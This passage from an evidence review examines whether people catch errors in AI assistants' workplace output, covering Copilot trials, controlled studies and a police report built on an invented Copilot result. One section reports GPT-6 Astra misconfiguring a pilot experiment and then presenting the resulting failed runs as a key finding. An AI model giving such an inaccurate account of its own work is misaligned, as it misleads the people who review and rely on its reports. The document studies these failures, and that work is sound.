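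Sun and colleagues measured how alike the documents were by comparing each one in a sample with its ten closest neighbours, on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning. The average was 0.83, the same as for files from a real company, compared with 0.69 for a collection of web pages. It is harder for a search to pick out the right file when others closely resemble it. In an extreme case, an old price list may differ from the current one only in its date and a few numbers.

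Twenty of the questions concern documents that contradict each other, and another 20 require the assistant to find every relevant document. A further 20 have no answer in the files, so the assistant should report that it can't find the information. For example, if an employee asks about parental leave in Dublin and the files contain only the London policy, an assistant that presents London's rules as Dublin's has fabricated the answer from a real document.

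*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025) tested AI search systems on a similar mix of chat messages, meeting transcripts and documents. Even the most advanced systems struggled, mainly because they didn't find the right material. Models did better when the researchers supplied all the data about the relevant product. They still didn't consistently follow the reasoning steps the questions required, so better search would remove only some of the errors.

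In 2023, Microsoft also asked 163 people to find information in a fictional company's files, emails and calendars, about half of them using Copilot. Those with Copilot finished 27% faster, and the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Like the meeting study, this one is now mainly of historical interest.

### Drafts and longer research

In another of Microsoft's 2023 studies, 62 people rated emails without knowing who or what had written them. They rated those written with Copilot 18% clearer and 19% more concise, but a clear and concise email can still contain errors, such as a wrong delivery date.

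In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a stricter test of whether models could do its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including short research reports, graphic design and planning experiments. Each of the six models received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. The models had one attempt at each task, without human help.

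Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the items on the rubrics that Epoch would use to evaluate its employees. This doesn't mean they completed 65% of the tasks. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment, such as designing an informative experiment.

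In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer had to check the experiment's setup to find the mistake, because the runs really had failed and the finding matched the results.

The 65% average may understate what the models can do across Epoch's work. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. The remaining tasks therefore lean towards work that models can't yet do. There are also few of them, all from a single research organisation, so the score could be quite different for other work, such as a sales team's proposals.

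In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of another six models met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included the two in the title, which then led Epoch's general index of AI capability. An assistant in Word or Docs may run on a similar model, but it works with different instructions, tools and access to files. Its user can also correct a draft over several rounds, while the models in the October test had only one attempt.

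## Do people notice the errors in controlled studies?

People often miss errors in AI output, even when asked to look for them. In a 2026 study, 11 professionals submitted AI-built models with the same basic flaw without noticing it. In an older study, data analysts who knew they were looking for mistakes noticed a problem in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the faulty analyses. Expert trivia players hardly ever replaced a correct answer with an AI's wrong one. These results are compatible because some participants had a much better chance of catching an error than others.

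### A model that predicted its own rule

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals from one large technology company 30 minutes to use an AI agent to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. They had to submit the prototype as a notebook, a file that combines code, results and text. The task came from a hiring test for data scientists, who had several days for it and couldn't use AI.

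The data didn't record which employees had left, and the researchers said so in the brief because dealing with the gap was part of the task. In a trial run with this brief, the agent invented a label for each employee using columns in the data, then trained a model to predict those labels from the same columns.

For example, an agent might label everyone who works more than ten hours of overtime a week as likely to leave. If it then trains a model to predict this label from overtime, the model only has to reproduce the ten-hour rule. It can predict the label correctly more than 90% of the time without containing any information about who really leaves.

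Fifteen of the 20 participants produced a trained model. Eleven of those models were circular in this way, and none of the people who submitted them noticed. Only two participants, both data scientists, recognised or deliberately avoided the problem.

Ma and colleagues divided the participants into eight experts and twelve novices, based on their self-rated data-science skills and experience. No novice recognised the flaw in their own model. But expertise gave limited protection, since 4 of the experts' 6 models were circular, compared with 7 of the novices' 9.

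Two novices used AI to check the work. One had agents criticise each other, and the other asked the agent whether the prototype included every required output. Both submitted complete notebooks with circular models. The question about required outputs couldn't have exposed the flaw, because a circular model still produces predictions, accuracy figures and charts. The researchers' AI grader also overlooked the circularity in some notebooks. Human graders corrected 15 of its 160 suggested scores, and most of the corrections concerned this flaw.

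Reading the output closely didn't make up for a lack of background knowledge. One designer said during the session that they "cannot really pick out issues, but I will keep reading". Another tried to go through the work line by line. Their notebooks both scored 38% for validity, below the novices' average of 50%.

The result of 11 out of 15 doesn't show how often people miss errors in ordinary work. Ma and colleagues chose a task that the agent reliably got wrong, and they present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The sample was small and came from one company, and participants had half an hour for work that normally takes days. They used a code editor with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas many office workers would use Excel. Nobody did the main task without AI, so it is unclear how many participants would have built a circular model unaided.

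### Finished work that its author couldn't explain

After the session, the researchers assessed whether participants knew what kind of model they had submitted, where the labels came from, which data it used, that the real labels were missing, and whether the model was circular.

The seven participants with high scores for understanding their work had completed 30.4% of what was required on average, while the eleven with low scores had completed 76.1%. The other two hadn't got far enough for the researchers to score their understanding. Notebooks from the high-understanding group were somewhat more valid, at 62% compared with 51%, but with so few participants that difference could easily be due to chance.

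Two designers completed all of the work but scored zero for understanding. One of them sent the agent only two prompts, the first mostly copied from the brief. A data scientist with a perfect understanding score completed 12.5% of the work, and said that building things personally makes it easier to know where to look later.

Experts scored an average of 51% for understanding and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One expert with low understanding had handed the work to three subagents. They took longer than expected, and the expert ran out of time before reviewing the result. Three experts and five novices couldn't say whether the data recorded who had left, although they had all received that information in the brief.

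Participants' trust in AI was more closely related to their confidence in the work than to its quality. Before the session, they rated how much they trusted AI agents and how comfortable they were delegating to them. These ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with confidence in the finished work (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but no clear relationship with its completeness or validity. With only 20 participants, the study could have missed a modest link. Still, a colleague's confidence in a spreadsheet made with AI may reflect their attitude to AI more than the quality of the spreadsheet.

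Novices also overestimated how closely they supervised the agent. Beforehand, participants rated themselves on a five-point scale from leaving everything to AI to full human involvement, and the researchers later rated each session on the same scale. Novices' self-ratings averaged 1.08 points higher than the researchers' ratings, while experts' were close to them. The self-ratings were about participants' usual work, though, so the unfamiliar task may explain part of the gap. Participants whom the researchers rated as more involved tended to understand more (correlation 0.73) but finish less (−0.59).

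### Errors planted in work for review

Ma and colleagues also tested how well the same 20 people could review work they hadn't made. Without AI, participants had to improve a plan for analysing how employees use Copilot, and then comment on a notebook that carried out a similar plan. The researchers had planted eight defects, five in both documents and three only in the notebook.

| Planted defect | People who caught it, out of 20 |
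|---|---|
| Leaving employees who never used Copilot out of a study of who adopts it | 14 |
| Measuring adoption in only one way | 12 |
| Comparing departments but not job levels | 12 |
| Showing correlations to managers as a bar chart | 8 |
| Treating any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 5 |
| A chart axis that makes tiny differences look large | 3 |
| Code that doesn't do what the text describes | 0 |
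| A write-up that never mentions that the result was close to zero | 0 |

Overall, readers caught the defects in 54 of 160 cases (34%). They could find the first five defects in the text itself. To find the last three, they had to compare the text or chart with the evidence behind it, and they did so in only 3 of 60 cases (5%).

The gap is partly due to the first five defects appearing in both documents, which gave participants two chances to catch each one. But even in the notebook alone, they caught these defects in 28 of 100 cases, far above 5%.

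The last defect in the table could easily occur in an ordinary report. The analysis found correlations of about −0.005 between Copilot use and time spent on collaboration, or practically no relationship. The interpretation covered what a high or a negative correlation would mean but left out the actual result. Every sentence in it was reasonable, so a reader had to look back at the numbers to notice the omission.

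The true catch rates may be a little higher, because the researchers asked for improvements and comments instead of a complete list of errors. Some participants may have noticed a defect but not thought it worth mentioning. That is more likely for a matter of judgment, such as the choice of chart, than for code that doesn't match its description.

### Spreadsheets built with an assistant

In *TableTalk*, Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared their experimental assistant of the same name with the Excel Copilot of autumn 2024. Twenty regular Excel users each did two 15-minute tasks in Excel itself, one with each assistant. One task was to calculate students' grades from weighted marks. The other was to work out hours and payments for several clients, with a higher rate for overtime.

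Participants did little testing or debugging with either assistant. Six other spreadsheet users later compared the finished files and found formula errors in files made with each assistant. Some errors, such as a wrong range, were simple to fix. One evaluator called some of the Copilot spreadsheets "completely wrong", and their faults included ignoring the grade weights.

Liang and colleagues conclude that participants relied too much on the formulas. This is plausible, but they didn't count how many errors participants saw and let through, so the study doesn't show how often people notice errors. Nobody finished either task in 15 minutes, and some of the faulty formulas may have been work in progress. The researchers had also told participants to try the AI first and to work by hand only if it failed.

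The evaluators' comments show how easily a spreadsheet can be polished without being correct. The evaluators preferred the TableTalk spreadsheet in 42 of 60 comparisons. Of their comments on its polish, 86% were positive, but only half of their comments on its correctness were.

One participant missed a change to a formula altogether. They wanted the sheet to show "Excellent" for a grade of 100, and kept describing the behaviour they wanted without looking at the formula. TableTalk eventually wrote:

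=IF(SUM(B2:H2)=100,"Excellent",SUM(B2:H2))

This formula shows "Excellent" if the marks add up to exactly 100 and the total if they don't. The values in the column stayed the same after the change, so the participant, who looked only at the results, didn't realise that TableTalk had edited anything. Users can miss a formula that ignores one of their conditions in the same way.

### How analysts check AI's work

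Two older studies give more detail about how people check AI output. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023), 22 people who analyse data at a software company reviewed work by ChatGPT's data-analysis tool. The errors were ones the tool had actually made. When asked how many items bought in November had been returned, it counted units instead of different products. In another case, it left products under the name "Nivea Men" out of a list of the best-rated Nivea products.

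The conditions favoured careful checking. The researchers warned participants that the analysis might contain mistakes, showed them one in a practice task and let them work at their own pace. They also provided the data at each step of the calculation, which ordinary assistants often don't show.

Participants carried out 52 checks, 39 of them on faulty analyses, and noticed a possible problem in 34. At least four of those 34 were false alarms about correct analyses. Based on the individual cases that Gu and colleagues list, participants noticed a problem in 25 to 30 of the 39 checks on faulty analyses (64% to 77%). The problem they noticed wasn't necessarily the actual error, so they may have correctly identified a smaller share of the errors.

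In 41 of the 52 checks, people began by reading the explanation or the code to check the procedure. They often looked at the data only after something had made them suspicious. This order works well when the mistake is in the procedure, such as a missing average. It works less well for the Nivea question, where filtering for "Nivea" looks sensible until someone finds the other brand name in the table.

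In *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024), Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues interviewed 15 people after they had used Bing Chat, then Microsoft's chatbot, on their own data problems. Several tried generated formulas on their data or on a small example. Others followed the links to the sources, although one said finding the sources without AI might be quicker. The same participant would accept an answer that "sounded right" unless they "really needed it to be right".

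Participants found checking slow, and harder in subjects they didn't know well. One described a strategy of verifying everything but said it wasn't always feasible. These are accounts of what people intended or remembered doing, so they can't show how many errors each method would catch.

More recently, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) linked users' actions in a chat to how much they over-relied on the model, and identified five patterns. Ma and colleagues, summarizing that work, report that people who took care to understand the task and moved through the material in small steps over-relied less.

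### When experts ignore good advice

Gor and colleagues studied trivia tournaments in which teams answered before they saw suggestions from two AI agents. The teams under-relied on the AI more often than they over-relied on it. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with a correct one from the AI, while the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where it could have.

The collaboration mostly worked. Teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the AI suggestions and 81.7% afterwards, slightly better than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AI answers.

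The 3.9% and the 1.7% have different denominators. The 3.9% is a share of the cases in which the team started wrong and the right answer appeared somewhere in the AI's output, while the 1.7% is a share of the cases in which the team started right and at least one agent was wrong. Across the study's 1,440 decisions, the published percentages work out to roughly 22 missed opportunities and at most about 10 cases in which the team was misled.

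But these figures leave out most of the wrong answers that teams accepted. In about half of all cases, teams had no answer of their own or weren't confident in it. They took an AI answer in 96.3% of those cases, and 73.4% of the answers they took were right. That works out to roughly 190 wrong answers accepted, far more than the about 10 cases in which a team gave up a right one.

Those teams weren't necessarily careless, since a team with no idea of the answer had little to lose by guessing and the AI was usually right. In an office, a wrong guess can do more harm than a blank. An employee who doesn't know a supplier's notice period can leave the line empty and ask a colleague, which is safer than sending out a date with a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

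Agreement from an AI could also mislead teams. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other offered the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, the rate at which teams abandoned a correct answer rose above 10%.

Teams improved with practice. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams chose the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. Players could see over several rounds how often each agent had been right, but office workers seldom get such quick feedback.

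### Why the results differ

The studies differ in how much people knew about the errors, and in how easily they could compare the AI's answer with something else.

| Study | Did people expect errors? | What could they compare the output with? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, main task | No specific warning about the AI's work | Their own knowledge and the brief | None of the 11 authors of circular models noticed |
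| Ma and colleagues, review | Yes, they were there to criticise | The text, code and results | 34% of planted defects caught |
| Gu and colleagues | Yes, after a warning and an example | The data at each step | A problem noticed in 64% to 77% of faulty analyses |
| Gor and colleagues | They could see the AI make mistakes | Their own earlier answer | Correct answers given up in 1.7% of the relevant cases |

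The percentages aren't directly comparable because each one measures something different. The table suggests that people do better when they have a specific reason to look for errors and something to check the output against. A user who asks an assistant for a budget summary and pastes it into an email usually has neither. They see the assistant's answer before forming their own, and they are trying to finish the email.

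Researchers also disagree about which behaviour to measure. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares earlier experiments by whether they examined scepticism, verification or reliance. One measured whether product researchers adopted a made-up answer from an AI-generated customer profile. Another looked at what people believed and intended to share after seeing AI-generated misinformation. People sometimes use answers they doubt, so an experiment that measures doubt may give a more reassuring result than one that measures use.

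None of these experiments planted errors in an ordinary email or meeting summary and counted how many people caught them. The closest is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tested a possible remedy. The researchers planted errors in an AI's plans for writing tasks but deliberately added none to the drafts, which are what an office worker would normally send.

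### Expertise, time pressure and task difficulty

Expertise helps people catch errors when they apply it. Only data scientists recognised the circular model, but an expert who handed everything to subagents could end up understanding as little as a novice. In the trivia tournaments, the strongest players weren't the best at using AI. One strong team ignored too much good advice, one weak team accepted too much bad advice, and the teams in the middle struck the best balance. Researchers can't assign expertise at random, so other differences between experts and novices may explain part of these results.

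The evidence on time pressure is weaker. A person with 30 minutes could plausibly skip the final review, and at least one of Ma and colleagues' participants ran out of time for it. Gu and colleagues' participants weren't under time pressure and noticed more errors. But the two groups also had different tasks, tools and warnings, and neither study varied the time people had, so neither shows how much difference an extra half hour would make.

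People are less likely to spot a mistake in a difficult task, because they are less likely to know what the right answer looks like. They may also learn little from the mistakes they do see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

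If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had just seen, a participant could expect to earn 45 cents per attempt after one failure but only 25 cents after five. The bids changed much less:

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Expected reward at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Participants had good reasons to bid less than the expected reward, since they had to write the prompts themselves and many people dislike risk. But if they had bid 60% of the expected reward each time, their average bid would have fallen from 27 cents to 15, and it fell only to 21. They noticed that one tool was worse than another but adjusted their bids too little.

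Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones. A tool that can't draw three boxes in a row seems less dependable than one that fails on a complicated chart. But the average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment tested whether people wanted to use the tool again after seeing it fail, so it doesn't show whether they would have noticed the failures themselves.

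## What do workplace trials and surveys show?

Most office workers who try AI assistants like them and report saving time. In a randomised study of 66 firms, workers with Copilot did spend less time on email. But few workplace studies have checked whether the finished work was right. One UK government department did so with 11 people, and those using Copilot wrote better summaries but did worse in Excel. All these trials began in 2023 or 2024, when Copilot could do much less than it can now.

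### What staff noticed in one department

The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) describes a trial of 1,000 Copilot licences from October to December 2024. About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November, listing each task they used Copilot for. It received 300 usable diaries (a 32% response rate), which recorded 1,424 uses. The most common uses were summarising meetings and writing emails.

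In the diary, 22% of respondents said they had come across false or misleading information presented as fact at some point in the trial, 43% said they had not and 11% weren't sure. Most of the others left the question blank. Among those who answered yes or no, about a third said yes.

The 22% is a share of people, so it isn't an error rate. Someone who found one false statement in fifty summaries counts the same as someone who found ten. The 43% who said no include anyone who received false information and believed it. People in controlled studies often miss errors even when looking for them, so the share who received false information was probably higher than 22%.

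In interviews, users said they regularly checked Copilot's output, but some checked less thoroughly if they weren't going to share it. In 51% of the cases where people used Copilot to write an email, they spent less time checking than they would have without it. The diary data don't show whether this was because Copilot's drafts needed less checking or because people checked them less carefully.

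### Better summaries and worse spreadsheets

To check the diaries, the department watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. One pair of tasks was to analyse a dataset in Excel and present the results on a slide. The other was to summarise two reports and write a short email about them. An analyst scored the work from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Minutes with / without Copilot | Accuracy with / without Copilot | Quality with / without Copilot |
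|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of two reports | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Short email | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| Excel analysis | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| Slide | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |

Copilot users finished the summary in less than a third of the time and scored higher. They also finished the slide faster, but it was much less accurate. With only two or three people in each group, one skilled Excel user could account for much of the difference. The same three people also produced both poor results, and they may have carried mistakes from the analysis over to the slide.

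The Excel result doesn't match the diaries. Diary keepers were satisfied with Copilot in at least 74% of the cases where they used it for data analysis, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 0.6 hours each time. In the observed Excel task, people took longer with Copilot and did worse. The written tasks showed similar trends to the diaries, but the department notes that the Excel and PowerPoint results conflict with them. Its conclusion nevertheless says that the observed tasks showed similar trends to the diaries, and that this suggests bias had little effect on the estimates.

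These sessions took place in February and March 2025. Newer agents make very few mistakes on short Excel tasks, so the low scores are a poor guide to today's product. The mismatch between what users reported and how well they did is more likely to last, because it depends on people as well as on the software.

### How the department counted time

Each diary entry recorded how long a task took with Copilot and how long the person thought it would have taken without it. Subtracting the first from the second can exaggerate the saving. Suppose someone spends half an hour making an image with Copilot and thinks it would have taken two hours by hand. The subtraction gives a saving of an hour and a half, but if they would never have made the image without Copilot, they have spent half an hour on extra work.

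The department counted such cases as a loss of the time spent. It did the same when people didn't use what Copilot produced. The correction made a large difference to some tasks:

| Task | Hours saved before correction | Hours saved after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had improved productivity. It collected little data on this, so this doesn't show that productivity stayed the same. Some users said they spent the extra time on more strategic work, and others went to training sessions or for a walk at lunchtime. Six colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement.

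### The estimate of 26 minutes a day

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers a much larger trial over the same three months, with 20,000 staff in 12 organisations, including the Department for Business and Trade. The 7,115 users who answered a survey estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

Respondents chose from ranges of time saved, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service used the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. The result depends on how well people could judge how long the work would have taken without Copilot. People who enjoy using a tool may overestimate how much it helps.

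The survey also did not correct for unused output or extra tasks. Users reported saving 19 minutes on presentations and 9 minutes on communication tasks such as scheduling meetings. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, the corrected saving was zero for presentations, and scheduling took 0.6 hours longer with Copilot. The comparison is rough because the diaries contained only 14 cases of scheduling and the methods differed, but it shows how much the result can depend on how researchers calculate time savings.

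Enthusiastic users may also have been more likely to answer the survey. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, while around 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. If the people who didn't answer had saved no time, the average for all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes (26 × 7,115 ÷ 20,000). They probably saved some time, but not necessarily as much as the respondents.

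Even an accurate estimate of time saved would leave out mistakes. If an employee accepts a faulty summary in two minutes instead of writing a correct one in 20, the survey records 18 minutes saved and omits any time a colleague later spends correcting the summary.

### A randomised study of work patterns

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half of the workers received Copilot. Microsoft's software recorded how everyone used email, documents and meetings for six months, so the study didn't have to rely on users' estimates.

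Before the study, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours, or about 15 minutes per working day. The 1.3-hour average includes people who received Copilot but rarely used it. Dillon and colleagues estimated a reduction of 3.6 hours, or 31%, for those who used it in at least half the weeks.

The researchers estimated the time saved by regular users by dividing the effect of receiving Copilot by the share of workers who became regular users because they received it. They didn't compare regular users directly with everyone else because people who take to a new tool may differ in other ways. The published effects, 1.3 hours for receiving Copilot and 3.6 hours for using it regularly, imply a share of about 36% (1.3 ÷ 3.6). This method attributes the whole saving to regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved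 some time.

The 1.3-hour figure is stronger evidence than the 26 minutes in the government survey, because it comes from a comparison with similar workers who didn't receive Copilot. That figure also makes it less likely that users only imagined saving time. Workers replied to about as many email threads as before, so they seem to have done a similar amount of email work in less time.

Time in meetings didn't change significantly, although workers used Copilot most often in Teams. Documents that several people worked on were finished sooner, but there was no clear effect across all documents. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle their own inbox right away, while shorter meetings require colleagues to agree. Most of the participants' close colleagues didn't have Copilot.

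The researchers couldn't tell from these measurements whether the work was correct, because they didn't see the content of any emails, documents or meetings. The software counted time on email from when a worker opened a message until they stopped reading messages. A worker who read a summary and never opened the thread would therefore have spent less time on email, whether the summary was right or wrong. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft at the time, but they had full control over which results they published.

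### When checking uses up the time saved

At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, 300 people took part in a six-month Copilot trial that began in January 2024. *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 27 of them. Only six felt that Copilot had met their expectations. Many liked its meeting summaries and its help with emails, but found it less useful for handling complex data in Excel or producing finished documents.

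Some participants said that checking and correcting Copilot's output used up the time it had saved. One "found it frustrating and it took longer than just doing things manually". Checking is also a problem for surveys of time savings, because the people who report the largest savings may include those who check least. If Copilot saves 20 minutes on a draft, a user who spends 15 minutes checking it saves only 5 minutes, while a colleague who skips the check saves the full 20.

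The interviews can't show how common these experiences were, because only 27 people took part, all from a research agency where accuracy matters a great deal. Staff from the IT department that ran the trial conducted the interviews, which may have made participants reluctant to complain. The results are also compatible with the UK government survey, in which 82% of users said they wouldn't want to go back to working without Copilot, since people can be disappointed by a tool and still find it worth keeping.

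### Confidence and critical thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers when they thought critically while using generative AI, and whether the AI changed how much effort this took. They described 936 examples from their own work. Participants reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability to do the task. According to Lee and colleagues, AI also shifted participants' critical thinking towards checking information, fitting the AI's answers into their work and overseeing the task.

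The pattern fits the idea that people who trust an assistant check it less, but the survey can't show that trust was the cause. People may trust AI most with easy jobs, such as correcting commas, that need little thought anyway. Lee and colleagues accounted for some differences between tasks and users, but a survey can't rule out all of them. The survey also relied on what people remembered about their own thinking, and someone who overlooked a problem wouldn't remember overlooking it.

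The survey also can't show that AI caused a loss of skill. Someone who thinks less about a report may still be able to think it through. People have lost skill if they do worse without AI than they used to, but Lee and colleagues didn't test what participants could do, either before or after they started using AI.

A study of skill loss would have to follow people over time. For example, researchers could test two groups without AI, give one group an assistant for a year, and then test both again without it. If the average score fell from 70 to 64 in the group with the assistant and from 70 to 69 in the other, the assistant would account for about five of the six points lost. Without the second group, the researchers might blame the assistant for all six. Dillon and colleagues' study had two randomly assigned groups and lasted six months, but it didn't test anyone's skills.

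Some users told the Department for Business and Trade that they struggled to readjust after losing their Copilot licences. The difficulty was greater among people with disabilities, some of whom had used Copilot to follow meetings or write more easily. Their difficulty may show how useful the tool was to them, and isn't evidence that they had lost skills.

### Poor AI work passed to colleagues

A user who doesn't check an assistant's work may leave its problems for someone else to fix. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) introduced the word "workslop" in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. A ten-page report that never answers the manager's question would be workslop, even if every sentence in it were true.

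The estimates come from an online survey of 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States, run by BetterUp, a company that sells leadership coaching, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40% of respondents had received workslop in the previous month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* adds that respondents thought 15.4% of the work they received was workslop, and that each case took them an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes. In the survey, 53% admitted to sending it at least sometimes.

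Workslop seems to pass most often between peers. Respondents attributed 40% of it to peers, 18% to staff who reported to them and 16% to managers, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*.

BetterUp also estimated that workslop costs a company with 10,000 employees about $9 million a year. The calculation is simple:

10,000 employees × 40% affected × $186 a month × 12 months = $8.9 million

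Every part of this estimate except the size of the company depends on the survey. The $186 is based on how much time respondents thought they had lost. The 40% depends on whether they correctly recognised AI-generated work, which can be hard to tell from a colleague's own vague writing. The calculation also assumes that the same share of people lose the same amount every month.

The survey is reasonable evidence that many office workers believe they receive poor AI-generated work and resent it. The senders' admissions make it more credible, because people have little reason to confess to something they haven't done. But nobody examined the documents, timed how long they took to fix, or measured how much poor work people sent each other before they had AI. The $9 million is therefore a rough estimate of what workslop might cost, and it doesn't show how much of that AI added. BetterUp sells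 coaching to employers, so it may benefit from concern about workslop.

Even so, the government's estimate that Copilot saves users 26 minutes a day leaves out the time colleagues lose to workslop. If one person saves 20 minutes on a report and a colleague needs two hours to make sense of it, the organisation loses 100 minutes. A survey that asks users how much time Copilot saved them would record only the 20 minutes.

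### A football match that never happened

In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised a safety group in Birmingham on a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October the group decided to bar the visiting club's supporters. The police then wrote a report for a 24 October meeting, where the group was to reconsider the decision. The report described Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent match in the UK, against West Ham United in November 2023.

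The two clubs had played no such match. In a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary reports that a member of the force traced the error to a Microsoft Copilot search (Cooke, 2026). According to the parliamentary Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), some of the force's key claims about disorder at an earlier match in Amsterdam also came from Copilot.

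The invented match would have been easy to check against a list of fixtures. The committee concluded that the police "failed to do even basic due diligence". Cooke found that some material in the report hadn't gone through the force's intelligence unit, so nobody had properly validated it. Once the match was in an official document, readers couldn't tell that it had come from an AI tool. The chief constable twice denied to MPs that it had, then wrote to correct this. The committee accepted that the chief constable hadn't known about the unauthorised use of Copilot.

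The chief constable stepped down in January 2026 amid the row over the ban, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026). In August the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not yet reached any findings.

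Copilot's contribution to the ban itself is harder to determine. The Sky News report *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) gives it a central role. But the invented match can't have caused the first decision, because it appeared in a report written afterwards. The committee found that a police letter of 10 October already contained some questionable information from an AI search. Cooke found that the police didn't repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, although the commanders would have had them in mind.

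Cooke also blamed confirmation bias, and people made some of the other mistakes without AI. For example, the report stated that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200. The chief constable later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption".

Unchecked errors in office files are also much older than AI assistants. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, examined 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures since 1995, 71 of which involved ordinary mistakes in formulas, typing or handling data. In 2024, for instance, Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that it had lost about $92 million because of one wrong date. Thorne and Collins point out that such a collection consists mostly of severe cases, because errors that people catch in time or never trace rarely reach the news. The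 same is probably true of errors made with AI, so news reports can't show whether assistants have increased or reduced the rate of serious mistakes.

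## Do explanations, sources and warnings help people judge the output?

Links to good sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but most people don't open them. Explanations tend to make people accept an answer more readily whether it is right or wrong, and general warnings that AI can make mistakes seem to change little. How much any of these helps depends largely on how long it takes to check an answer.

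### When a check is worth the time

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain by catching an error, usually without noticing that they do so. In units of time, a check is worthwhile if:

chance of an error × share of errors the check finds × time an error costs > time the check takes

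Suppose 5% of an assistant's summaries contain an error, and the user later loses 60 minutes to each error. The expected loss is 3 minutes per summary (0.05 × 60). A 10-minute check takes more time than it saves, even if it finds every error. A 2-minute check saves time overall if it finds more than two-thirds of the errors.

Errors can also take up other people's time. If the user and three colleagues each lose 60 minutes to the same mistake, the total is 240 minutes, and the expected loss rises to 12 minutes per summary. The 10-minute check now saves the team time overall, but the user who does it still loses 7 minutes on average.

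| Chance of an error | Expected loss to the user | Checks worth the user's time | Expected loss to all four people | Checks worth the team's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 minutes | 2-minute check | 12 minutes | Both checks |
| 1% | 0.6 minutes | Neither | 2.4 minutes | 2-minute check |

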